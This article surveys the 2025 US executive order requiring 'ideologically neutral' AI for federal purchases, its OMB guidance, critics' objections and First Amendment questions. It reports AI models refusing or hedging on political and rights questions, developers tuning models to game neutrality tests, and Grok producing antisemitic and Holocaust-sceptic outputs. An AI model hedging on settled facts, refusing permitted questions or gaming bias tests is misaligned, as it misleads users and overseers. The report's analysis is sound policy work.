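# Objections from the left and from civil-liberties groups to government rules requiring politically neutral AI

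## What the 2025 order requires and who objects to it

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Civil-liberties groups, civil-rights groups and some Democratic politicians object that officials will decide what counts as neutral, and that companies will extend the changes they make to comply to the products they sell to everyone else.

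The 2025 order is a neutrality mandate, meaning a government rule that attaches a legal or financial consequence to the political slant of answers from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The order covers only government purchasing, but in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a related policy for AI products sold to the public.

### The text of the order

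The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is based on two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Under the order's truth-seeking requirement, a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is ...".

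To meet the order's requirement of ideological neutrality, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion, a term for programmes meant to widen opportunity for under-represented groups). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. So a model may write a speech in favour of gun control if an official asks for one.

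The order's instructions to the White House budget office help clarify when a judgment counts as readily visible. The office must let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), specifications, test results or similar documents. Vendors should not normally have to hand over model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On a generous reading, this turns much of the neutrality principle into a disclosure rule, so a developer could sell an opinionated model as long as it published the opinions. It is unclear how far that reading goes, because the ban on manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas" has no exception of its own. A strict official could hold a vendor to that ban whatever the vendor had published.

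The order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "partisan", "neutral" or "ideological dogma". The closest it comes is a description of DEI in the opening statement of purpose. That description includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race and sex, and discriminating on either basis. Most people would call these defects if they agreed that a model had them. The description also includes "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory (a school of legal scholarship that treats racism as built into laws and institutions), "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality (the idea that disadvantages of race, sex and class compound one another) and systemic racism. These concepts are harder to handle because a model may need to discuss them. Social scientists study unconscious bias, for example, and disagree about how well anyone can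 measure it, and a model cannot answer a question about that research without in some sense incorporating the concept. Presumably the drafters meant endorsing these concepts rather than mentioning them, but they did not put that distinction in the order.

### From the order to contract terms

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it about three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to include contract requirements on the two principles in every new request for bids on an LLM. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they use an option to extend one. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their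 purchasing procedures.

The agency then asks the vendor for information. At a minimum it must request:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests;
- tutorials, guides or other resources for users;
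- a channel, which can be as simple as an email inbox, for telling the vendor about outputs that violate the principles.

A large developer will usually have most of this ready. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, may ask for further evidence. It can request the system prompt, particularly the parts that govern answers where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can ask how the developer shaped the model's answers in post-training, the stage after the model has learned from text. It can also ask which outputs the filters block, and whether the developer changed anything to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which as worded includes US states. The agency can request the results of bias tests too, such as Vought's example of testing with pairs of prompts on political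 topics. A tester might ask for the best case for raising the minimum wage and then the best case against, and compare the two answers' length, quality and how readily the model gave them.

Vought's memorandum sets no pass mark and does not require agencies to run their own tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, called the guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, sees that as a weakness. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objected that vendors in effect grade themselves and can make the cards as vague as they like. Hickok was more worried that the biggest suppliers already held contracts to which the new terms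 might not apply for some time.

Once a model is in use, agency staff must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Hickok complained that feedback goes mostly to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. That is true of the vendor's feedback channel, but agencies must also set up their own reporting process. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. To make that possible, Vought advised agencies to label the relevant documentation requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. Under the order, a vendor that still loses its contract for noncompliance after a reasonable period to fix the problem must also pay the cost of removing the model.

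The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies that take a model under a free open-source licence need only check it with due diligence. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. OMB does not appear to have amended it so far, and other agencies have been adding their own rules. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set 19 October 2026 as the start date for its AI contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon memo on the two principles four days after that date.

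Vought's memorandum rest​ated the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". A contracting officer who reads only the memorandum therefore sees a rule that singles out no ideology. The order remains in force, and contracts must still require compliance with the principles as the order defines them. But the text agencies use from day to day is milder than the text most critics were attacking. Most of them were writing in July and August 2025, months before the memorandum existed.

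### The administration's reasons

Trump's stated reason for the order is accuracy. The order says that Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, and that ideologies built into a model distort that information. It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies and says it "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". It gives three examples: a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in generated images; a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races; and a model whose answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, repeats two of these examples and adds that biased outputs erode public trust in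 AI.

The order also states, as its defenders can point out, that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work when private customers buy them. As a buyer, however, the government has an obligation not to purchase models that sacrifice truthfulness to an agenda. Just before signing the order, Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality", in remarks that Tech Policy Press reproduced.

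At least the first example describes a real failure. Google's image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and Black Nazi soldiers in 2024, as Route Fifty noted in *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025). But all three examples involve bias in the same political direction. Earlier in the month Trump signed the order, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments after an update that instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The order does not mention this incident, and the Pentagon signed a contract with xAI the week after it happened. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the biases at issue, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal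 dollars* (2025). Critics took this as evidence that the order's definition of "neutral" was narrower than impartiality.

### Who objects, and on what ground

Critics oppose the order for different reasons. Some are defending efforts to fight discrimination, some free speech, and some factual accuracy, and several organisations combine these arguments.

The Leadership Conference (2025), a coalition of civil-rights organisations, makes the clearest anti-discrimination objection. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, senior director of its technology centre, wrote on the day of signing that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works, and called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". The coalition worries that developers will stop trying to prevent models from treating people worse because of their race or sex when banks, hospitals and employers use them.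 The American Civil Liberties Union raised a similar concern about the AI Action Plan, which the White House released the same day, but its statement did not mention the order by name. ACLU counsel Cody Venzke objected to the plan's proposal to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks. He also warned that the plan's demand that contractors' systems be free of "top-down ideological bias" could censor how AI discusses race, gender, climate or inequality.

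The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that reducing bias makes models more accurate. EFF (2025) pointed out that people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population, while 80 per cent of the prisoners in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion had darker skin. Over 90 per cent of AI-generated judges were men, although about a third of real judges are women. Trump's complaint about the Founding Fathers is similar, since he also objects that generated pictures misrepresent the world. He and EFF disagree about which kind of error is common, and whether developers who correct one kind tend to cause the other.

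EFF's other objection is about speech. It accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoint, but argues that the government may not use that power to influence what is available to the public. EFF expects features built for lucrative federal contracts to reach ordinary users as well. The objection draws on the legal ideas of compelled speech and viewpoint discrimination. Compelled speech is government forcing a private speaker to express or carry a message the speaker would not choose, such as a town making every shopkeeper hang a poster praising the mayor. Viewpoint discrimination is government treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses, such as a city letting supporters of a new stadium rally in the park but not opponents. Whether a purchasing condition amounts to either is a constitutional question with case law on both sides.

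Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the speech objection more bluntly. On the day the order was signed, Markey (2025) wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, calling the effort "patently unconstitutional" and urging them to fight it. He argued that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions have a strong financial reason to avoid chatbot answers that would upset the administration, even if no official asks for a change. He also cited a post by Grok to the effect that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right", but a chatbot's output about its own training is poor evidence of how its developer trained it.

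In the statement Axios quoted, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could "weaponize for its own ideological ends". *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes a statement by Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, who wrote that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". Vagueness matters to the speech argument because a company that cannot tell what a rule prohibits will tend to avoid speech that the rule may allow.

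The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is mainly concerned about the order's effect on factual accuracy. Its *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that, under the order, companies are expected to conform to "the administration's version of reality". They might comply, for example, by blocking questions about climate change, instructing a model to deny its effects, or treating presidential orders as authoritative sources. The Brennan Center thought it was too early to say what companies would do, and acknowledged that they might instead placate the administration with talk of neutrality and change little. OpenAI gave some early sign of this the day after the signing, when it announced that it believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the order, according to MarketBeat.

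A milder version of the worry about accuracy applies even if no official dictates any fact. A company anxious to look neutral might have its model present both sides of every question on which politicians disagree, including questions that the evidence has answered. This would be false balance, or both-sidesism, which means presenting a claim and its denial as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, a radio host misleads listeners about smoking by giving equal time to a lung specialist and a man who thinks smoking is harmless, then leaving listeners to make up their own minds.

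Some critics have tried to use the order's truth-seeking principle instead of opposing it. Hickok's organisation joined a coalition that warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violated the order, citing outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust-denial talking points. These critics value the promise of accuracy but object that the administration has not enforced it against a favoured supplier. They can do little more than complain, because the order expressly gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

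## Would neutral AI treat settled facts as open questions? The 2020 election, climate change and vaccines

Critics who expect the 2025 order to make AI less accurate often treat two different outcomes as one. The first is false balance, where a model gives both sides of a question that the evidence has answered. For example, if a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model answers that experts disagree. The second is official truth, where officials use the purchasing rule to push models towards the government's version of events, so the model gives the parent the health secretary's opinion.

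The Brennan Center worries mainly about official truth, which it pointed out developers could produce with existing techniques. Companies already train and instruct chatbots not to explain how to build bombs, and could use the same methods to make them play down climate change. These methods sometimes fail, so a model steered this way would still give accurate answers some of the time. Keyword filters are even cruder. In 2024 ChatGPT refused prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered if the user typed "Jonathan L. Zittrain", and a filter on "climate change" would similarly miss "global warming".

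The distinction matters because false balance can arise without any official wanting it, and better tests would reduce it. Those tests would not protect against official truth if an official decided which answers counted as correct.

Defenders of the order can reply that its truth-seeking principle forbids both outcomes, since it requires accuracy and scientific inquiry. On a plain reading they are right, because a model that called the 2020 result an open question would break the principle. But the principle also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information" is contradictory, and the order does not name anyone to decide which information is reliable.

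### The three facts

Joe Biden won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Donald Trump and his allies lost more than 60 lawsuits over the result, and Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed it. Trump still says the election was stolen, and in January 2026 the FBI seized 2020 ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. The 2025 order does not mention the election, so false balance seems a more likely risk than the government imposing its own version of the facts. Many Republican voters share Trump's view, and a cautious developer might have its model avoid taking a side. For the government to impose its version, an official would have to object to an accurate answer. The Brennan Center thinks this could happen informally, after an answer that offends the administration goes viral.

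The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded in 2021 that human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the planet. Trump called climate change a "con job" at the United Nations in September 2025. Two months earlier, the AI Action Plan had proposed deleting references to climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks. This is weak evidence for the fear of an official truth. The proposal shows which subjects the administration would like developers to drop, but it doesn't dictate any model's answers about the climate. A developer who followed that preference might have its model provide less information about climate change without making any false statements.

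The evidence on vaccines is just as clear. Decades of research show that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe and effective, as Mogensen noted in *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule*. Studies show no link between vaccines and autism, according to the Guardian report excerpted in SEJ's *Trump Signs Order Attempting To Override CDC Vaccine Schedule*. On 10 August 2026 Trump signed *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*. The order still recommends measles vaccination for all children, but it calls for replacing the combined shot with three separate ones once manufacturers offer them in the United States, and for giving all childhood vaccines at separate medical visits where feasible. It moves some vaccines, including those for influenza and rotavirus, to a category in which families decide with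 a doctor. The word "autism" does not appear in the order, but Trump said at the signing that the recommendations had to do with "autism in particular", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Signs an Executive Order on Vaccination Schedules* (2026).

A vaccine schedule is partly a policy choice, and rich countries' schedules differ. A model can accurately report the new recommendations as the president's, but it would mislead people if it treated them as evidence that the combined shot is dangerous. The fear of the government imposing an official truth is more realistic here than for the election, because there is an official order, and it directs every agency to take "any appropriate steps to advance" the recommendations. An agency could stretch that to cover what its health chatbot tells parents. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, judged in *The White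 House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that the order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, since courts had blocked similar moves and states increasingly set their own policies.

Vaccines also show a problem with the idea of a settled fact, which depends on competent institutions agreeing. In November 2025, with no change in the research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its website to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. A developer who defines "reliable information" as whatever federal health agencies publish would now have to treat the question as open, and would create false balance by following the official position.

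### How a bias test can reward hedging

Journalists produced false balance long before chatbots existed, without any government requiring it. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes alone explain it. In a 2013 experiment, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found that people who read an article giving both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines were safe, and more inclined to think experts were divided, than people who read only that there was no link.

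Reporters hedged because their profession rewarded the appearance of fairness, and a developer could make its AI hedge to raise a test score. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, 90 concern values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and 10 concern settled facts, such as whether Biden won in 2020. The tester awards one point for each answer that gives both sides.

| | Two-sided answers on 90 values prompts | Two-sided answers on 10 factual prompts | Score |
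|---|---|---|---|
| Model that hedges on everything | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model that states the facts plainly | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A developer who chooses by score will release the model that hedges on everything, even though the other model better meets the order's own standard of truthfulness. A model could also score 90 by hedging on all ten facts and taking a side on ten of the values questions, which would be worse on both facts and values.

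Paired prompts, which agencies may ask vendors about under the budget office's memorandum, can have the same effect. If a tester asks a model why the 2020 election was fair and then why it was stolen, an accurate model will answer the first prompt in detail and correct the premise of the second. A tester who looks only for differences between the answers will record a lean to the left. To get a perfect score, the model would have to argue both cases equally well or refuse both. The automated judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) similarly scores paired topics from 0 for symmetric treatment up to 2 for clear asymmetry, and notes which side the asymmetry favours. That scale is sensible for gun control, but it would penalise accuracy on the election pair. The memorandum has no pass mark, so the danger depends largely on which pairs testers choose and what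 developers do with the results.

The obvious remedy is to score factual accuracy separately from balance. In the example above, both models would get 90 out of 90 for balance, but the hedging model would get 0 out of 10 for accuracy and the one that states the facts plainly would get 10. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* partly separates the two. One of its five measures of bias counts language that dismisses a user's viewpoint "beyond factual disagreement", so a model can correct a user without losing marks on that measure.

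David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock go further in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. They score each model on viewpoint preference (VP), meaning how far it favours one side, and on epistemic integrity (EI), which covers factual recall, calibrated forecasts and fair weighing of evidence. They define ideological bias as VP × (1 − EI), reasoning that a preference matters less in a model that follows the evidence. A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.5 and an integrity score of 0.9 would have a bias of only 0.05. But a model that never favours a side has a bias of zero however bad its facts are, so a buyer who looked at the bias figure without the integrity score would still reward the hedging model.

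Separate scoring also requires someone to sort questions of fact from questions of value. Whether humans have caused most recent warming is a factual question, and whether to tax carbon depends largely on values. But "Is climate change an emergency?" involves both, and the person who classifies it has a good deal of power over what counts as a neutral answer. If that person works for the administration, a fix meant to prevent false balance could let the government decide what counts as true.

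### What tests of chatbots have found

Recent tests of chatbots' politics have mostly asked about policy, so they bear on the three facts only indirectly. The clearest result on two-sided answers comes from a Washington Post test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which put more than two dozen political questions to several models and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent. Gemini was also the only model to make a case for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, which it presented alongside the case against.

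The questions Schaul described, on subjects such as the electoral college, wealth taxes and single-payer health care, all concern policy. The conquest question is a moral one, so Gemini's answer is not strictly false balance, but it suggests that a model used to giving both sides can do so even when most people don't think there are two respectable sides. The 30-word limit may have affected the results, since a model with so little room must often choose between making one argument properly and mentioning two. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

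The Post took its questions from an earlier study at Stanford and Dartmouth. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and co-author of the study, noted that people may agree on the facts about these topics and still disagree. He acknowledged that an answer people see as neutral may not be factually correct. The team planned to test questions with clear facts next, and Hall thought people might see even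 a just-the-facts tone as biased. If so, a developer who trained a model to minimise perceived slant would be training it to blur those facts.

Some critics think the left lean measured in AI models partly reflects facts. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told NPR that some people regard "basic facts with scientific basis" as left-leaning or "woke", a remark that The New Republic quoted in July 2026. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) offers some support for this view, having found a left lean in models trained on data about truthfulness. But facts cannot explain all of the lean, since a model that argues only for abolishing the electoral college has taken a side on a policy question. Rozado and Tetlock also report a left lean in tests where they held the evidence constant and changed only the political cues, for instance by asking a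 model to judge the same research design under a different political framing. In a 2026 update on Manifund, Rozado wrote that across thirty models this lean was modest when only the politics of a person attached to the work changed, and that it shrank as models became more capable. The lean was larger when the evidence itself had a political framing, and more capable models did no better in those tests.

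None of these studies traced a change in any model's answers to the order. The most direct check came in late 2025, when Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the answers with earlier results. Their report, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative in response to Washington, with the exception of Grok. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more political questions than its predecessor, though the researchers could only guess why. Their test predates the contract terms that agencies had to adopt by March 2026, so it cannot rule out a later effect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have reacted to the order by tuning models against tests of neutrality. At least some of this began earlier, since Meta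 was already advertising in April 2025 that the lean of its Llama 4 model was comparable to Grok's. The lack of regular testing makes any effect of the order hard to detect, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring.

### Can an answer be both neutral and accurate?

Many scholars doubt that full neutrality is possible, but do not conclude that developers should stop trying. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a position midway between left and right is still political, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight ways of approximating neutrality, including refusing to answer, labelling an answer as biased and presenting all reasonable viewpoints. They acknowledge that presenting all viewpoints can become both-sidesism,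 and that "reasonable" is hard to define. Their simple procedure for choosing among these methods works for "Where can I vote?" but works less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?"

Fisher and colleagues also found unnecessary hedging in models released before the order. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of them and avoided another 16.7 per cent. The models are old and the questions concern rights, so the results don't show what current models say about vaccines. But because these models hedged before the order, critics who find a chatbot hedging today cannot assume that the order is to blame.

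Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes letting people on each side of a dispute decide what is neutral. The best answer to a controversial question is then the one that the most people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with equal approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues tested a version of this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs scored 0.68 for approval among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. The default answers of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.60 and 0.72. People rarely disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained of false both-sidesism more often than people who disliked the default answers.

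The researchers deliberately chose questions of value, asking about carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. They suggest their method would also encourage accuracy on factual disputes, because each side would object to the other's errors. That seems too hopeful for the 2020 election. If many people on one side reject the true answer, the answer with the highest equal approval may well be vague. Stray's treatment of a flat-Earth question shows the difficulty. Stray would usually leave out the arguments for a flat Earth, but would include them for a user who believes in it, or if the belief became important enough in public debate. Claims about a stolen election are already that important. A model can include such a claim without false balance if it explains that the courts examined and rejected it, but people who believe the claim might not consider that a fair account of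 their view.

### Grok and the complaint to the budget office

The best-documented case of a company manually steering a chatbot's politics is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings. The New Republic listed other cases, drawing on reporting by PolitiFact. Grok's instructions were edited to stop it from naming Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to questions about baseball. The newly launched Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration.

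These episodes make official truth more technically plausible, because Musk could change an answer overnight and an official with enough influence over a vendor could ask for the same. They also suggest that changing a model's overall politics is harder. Grok moved to the right on one of the Brookings quizzes but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other, and in Schaul's test it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

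When Hickok's coalition complained to the budget office that federal use of Grok broke the 2025 order, its strongest example was that Grok had apparently expressed scepticism about the death toll of the Holocaust, a settled fact. A few bad outputs don't show how often a model gets such facts wrong, but they give an agency good reason to test it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking and accurate are "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

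Critics see a double standard, and they may be right, but timing is another possible explanation. xAI signed its 18-month government-wide contract in September 2025, before the budget office had issued its terms. That explanation will no longer apply once the contract ends in about March 2027.

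## Does a government purchasing rule compel speech?

Critics also argue that the 2025 order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by using public money to make private companies express the government's opinions. This argument is weak against a rule about the models that agencies buy for their own use, but much stronger if officials use contracts to change the chatbots that everyone else uses. Some of the critics make roughly the same distinction.

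### The argument step by step

No single critic sets out the whole argument, but together they make four claims:

1. A developer's choices about how its model answers are expression, so the First Amendment protects them.
2. The order disfavours particular ideas, which makes it viewpoint discrimination.
3. Federal contracts are valuable enough that companies will change their models to keep them.
4. Companies tend to serve all their customers from the same models, so the changes reach the public.

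Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), defended the claim about expression in a joint comment to the Federal Trade Commission. A model that has only learned from text is of little use for most tasks, so in post-training the developer gives it a personality, teaches it to answer questions and collects people's preferences about which answers are better. The groups argue that these steps take judgment, so there is no purely factual version of the model underneath. On this view, a developer that trains its chatbot not to take sides on affirmative action is making an editorial choice like a newspaper editor's.

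The claim about disfavoured ideas rests on the order's list of concepts, which includes critical race theory and systemic racism. Samir Jain of CDT pointed out, in a news story carried by Jewish World Review, that the order rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) described the administration's policy as top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment. Jain said only that the order risked a constitutional challenge, depending on how the administration carried it out.

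The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the same month as the order, and the Brennan Center sees these as a route to larger contracts. It thinks threatening to withhold contracts over a chatbot's answers could violate the First Amendment, but companies might give in rather than face years of litigation. Its evidence that the administration would retaliate is suggestive at best. Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, then backed down. Amazon sued in 2019 over a $10 billion military cloud contract that went to Microsoft, alleging that Trump was punishing Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. A court dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share.

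The Brennan Center also says changes would spread beyond government, since a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change for an assignment will probably get much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee reviewing grant applications. Route Fifty likewise expected the order to affect the whole industry, because the government buys so much. There is little evidence of this so far, since the Brookings quizzes of late 2025 found no rightward shift in mainstream chatbots other than Grok. Developers may also have little to change. AI scholars see no proof that anyone deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers, according to a report on Michigan Public (2025). If they are right, the order's ban on partisan judgments that developers "intentionally encode" would, read literally, require little of most vendors.

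### What the government may choose for itself

One reply is that the government is a customer. An agency can tell a speechwriter it hires what to write, and few people would call that censorship. Hughes (2025) explains in *Vast procurement powers of US on display* that the government cannot pass laws that bar certain types of speech, but it may send a message through its spending.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, concluded in Lawfare that the order is "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* reproduced the passage. R Street, a free-market think tank, thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely because the order does not directly regulate how companies produce models or how people use them. It still criticized the order, warning that letting officials define "ideological bias",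 even just for contracts, could set a dangerous precedent in which each administration targets different speech.

In 2025 EFF, an opponent of the order, accepted that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. In July 2026 EFF and two other opponents, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, wrote that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself procures. This concession carries some weight because they made it while attacking the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, which builds on the order, and calling the order unconstitutional too would have helped their case.

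R Street draws its conclusion too quickly, though, because the Supreme Court has struck down a funding condition that did not directly regulate anyone. Two of the Court's cases show roughly where the limit on such conditions is.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred family-planning clinics from using federally funded projects to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Court reasoned that the government had simply chosen to pay for one activity and not another. Clinics could still promote or provide abortion if they kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

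*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned grants to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Congress required most organisations that took the money to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some objected, partly because the policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes on preventing the disease. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement six to two because it affected the organisations' speech outside the funded programme. An organisation can't profess a belief while spending the grant and disown it the rest of the time. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that the line between acceptable and unacceptable conditions is "hardly clear", partly because the government can always describe the programme so broadly that it includes the condition.

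Both cases are about grants, and the government probably has at least as much freedom when it buys a tool for its own staff. Suppose the Social Security Administration buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, and the contract forbids unprompted opinions about systemic racism. The vendor adds an instruction to the agency's version and leaves the public version unchanged. This is very close to *Rust*, because the government has decided what its own pensions service will tell people, and the vendor can still express any views it likes through its other products.

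Now suppose that an answer from the vendor's free public chatbot goes viral and offends an official, who tells the company to change it for everyone or lose the pensions contract. The change would not improve the pensions chatbot. The official is using the contract to control speech outside it, which is what the Court ruled out in the 2013 case. The vendor would have a good claim if it could prove what happened, but it might not want to sue its own customer.

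The difficult cases are in between, as when an agency asks for changes only to its own version and the vendor changes the shared model because maintaining two is a nuisance. EFF would still object, since the public gets a different chatbot because of a federal contract. But the vendor could have avoided that outcome, and in *Rust* the Court upheld the restrictions even though clinics had to pay for separate premises if they wanted to do both kinds of work. The cost of separation therefore matters a good deal. Writing a different system prompt for one customer costs little, and Anthropic has offered special models to national-security agencies since 2025. Training a second top-tier model from scratch just for the government would be extremely expensive. If a vendor could meet an agency's demand only by doing that, the condition would in practice govern the public product too, and the critics'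 argument would be much stronger.

The order makes such a demand less likely. It tells the budget office to allow for technical limitations and to give vendors latitude in how they comply, as the Brennan Center acknowledges.

### Can a vendor follow the rule?

A separate objection is that nobody can tell what compliance would look like. It became most pressing over a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA issued the first draft on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft required models to be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". This restored a reference to DEI that Vought's memorandum had dropped three months earlier.

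CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026) asked GSA to revise or strike these terms. They complained that the draft relied on broad concepts such as "objectivity" without explaining what they would mean in practice. They also repeated the conclusion of an earlier CDT post, *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*, that developers can neither define ideological neutrality in technical terms nor measure it. That conclusion is slightly overstated, since researchers do measure approximations of neutrality, but there is no agreed test that a vendor could pass to be sure of complying.

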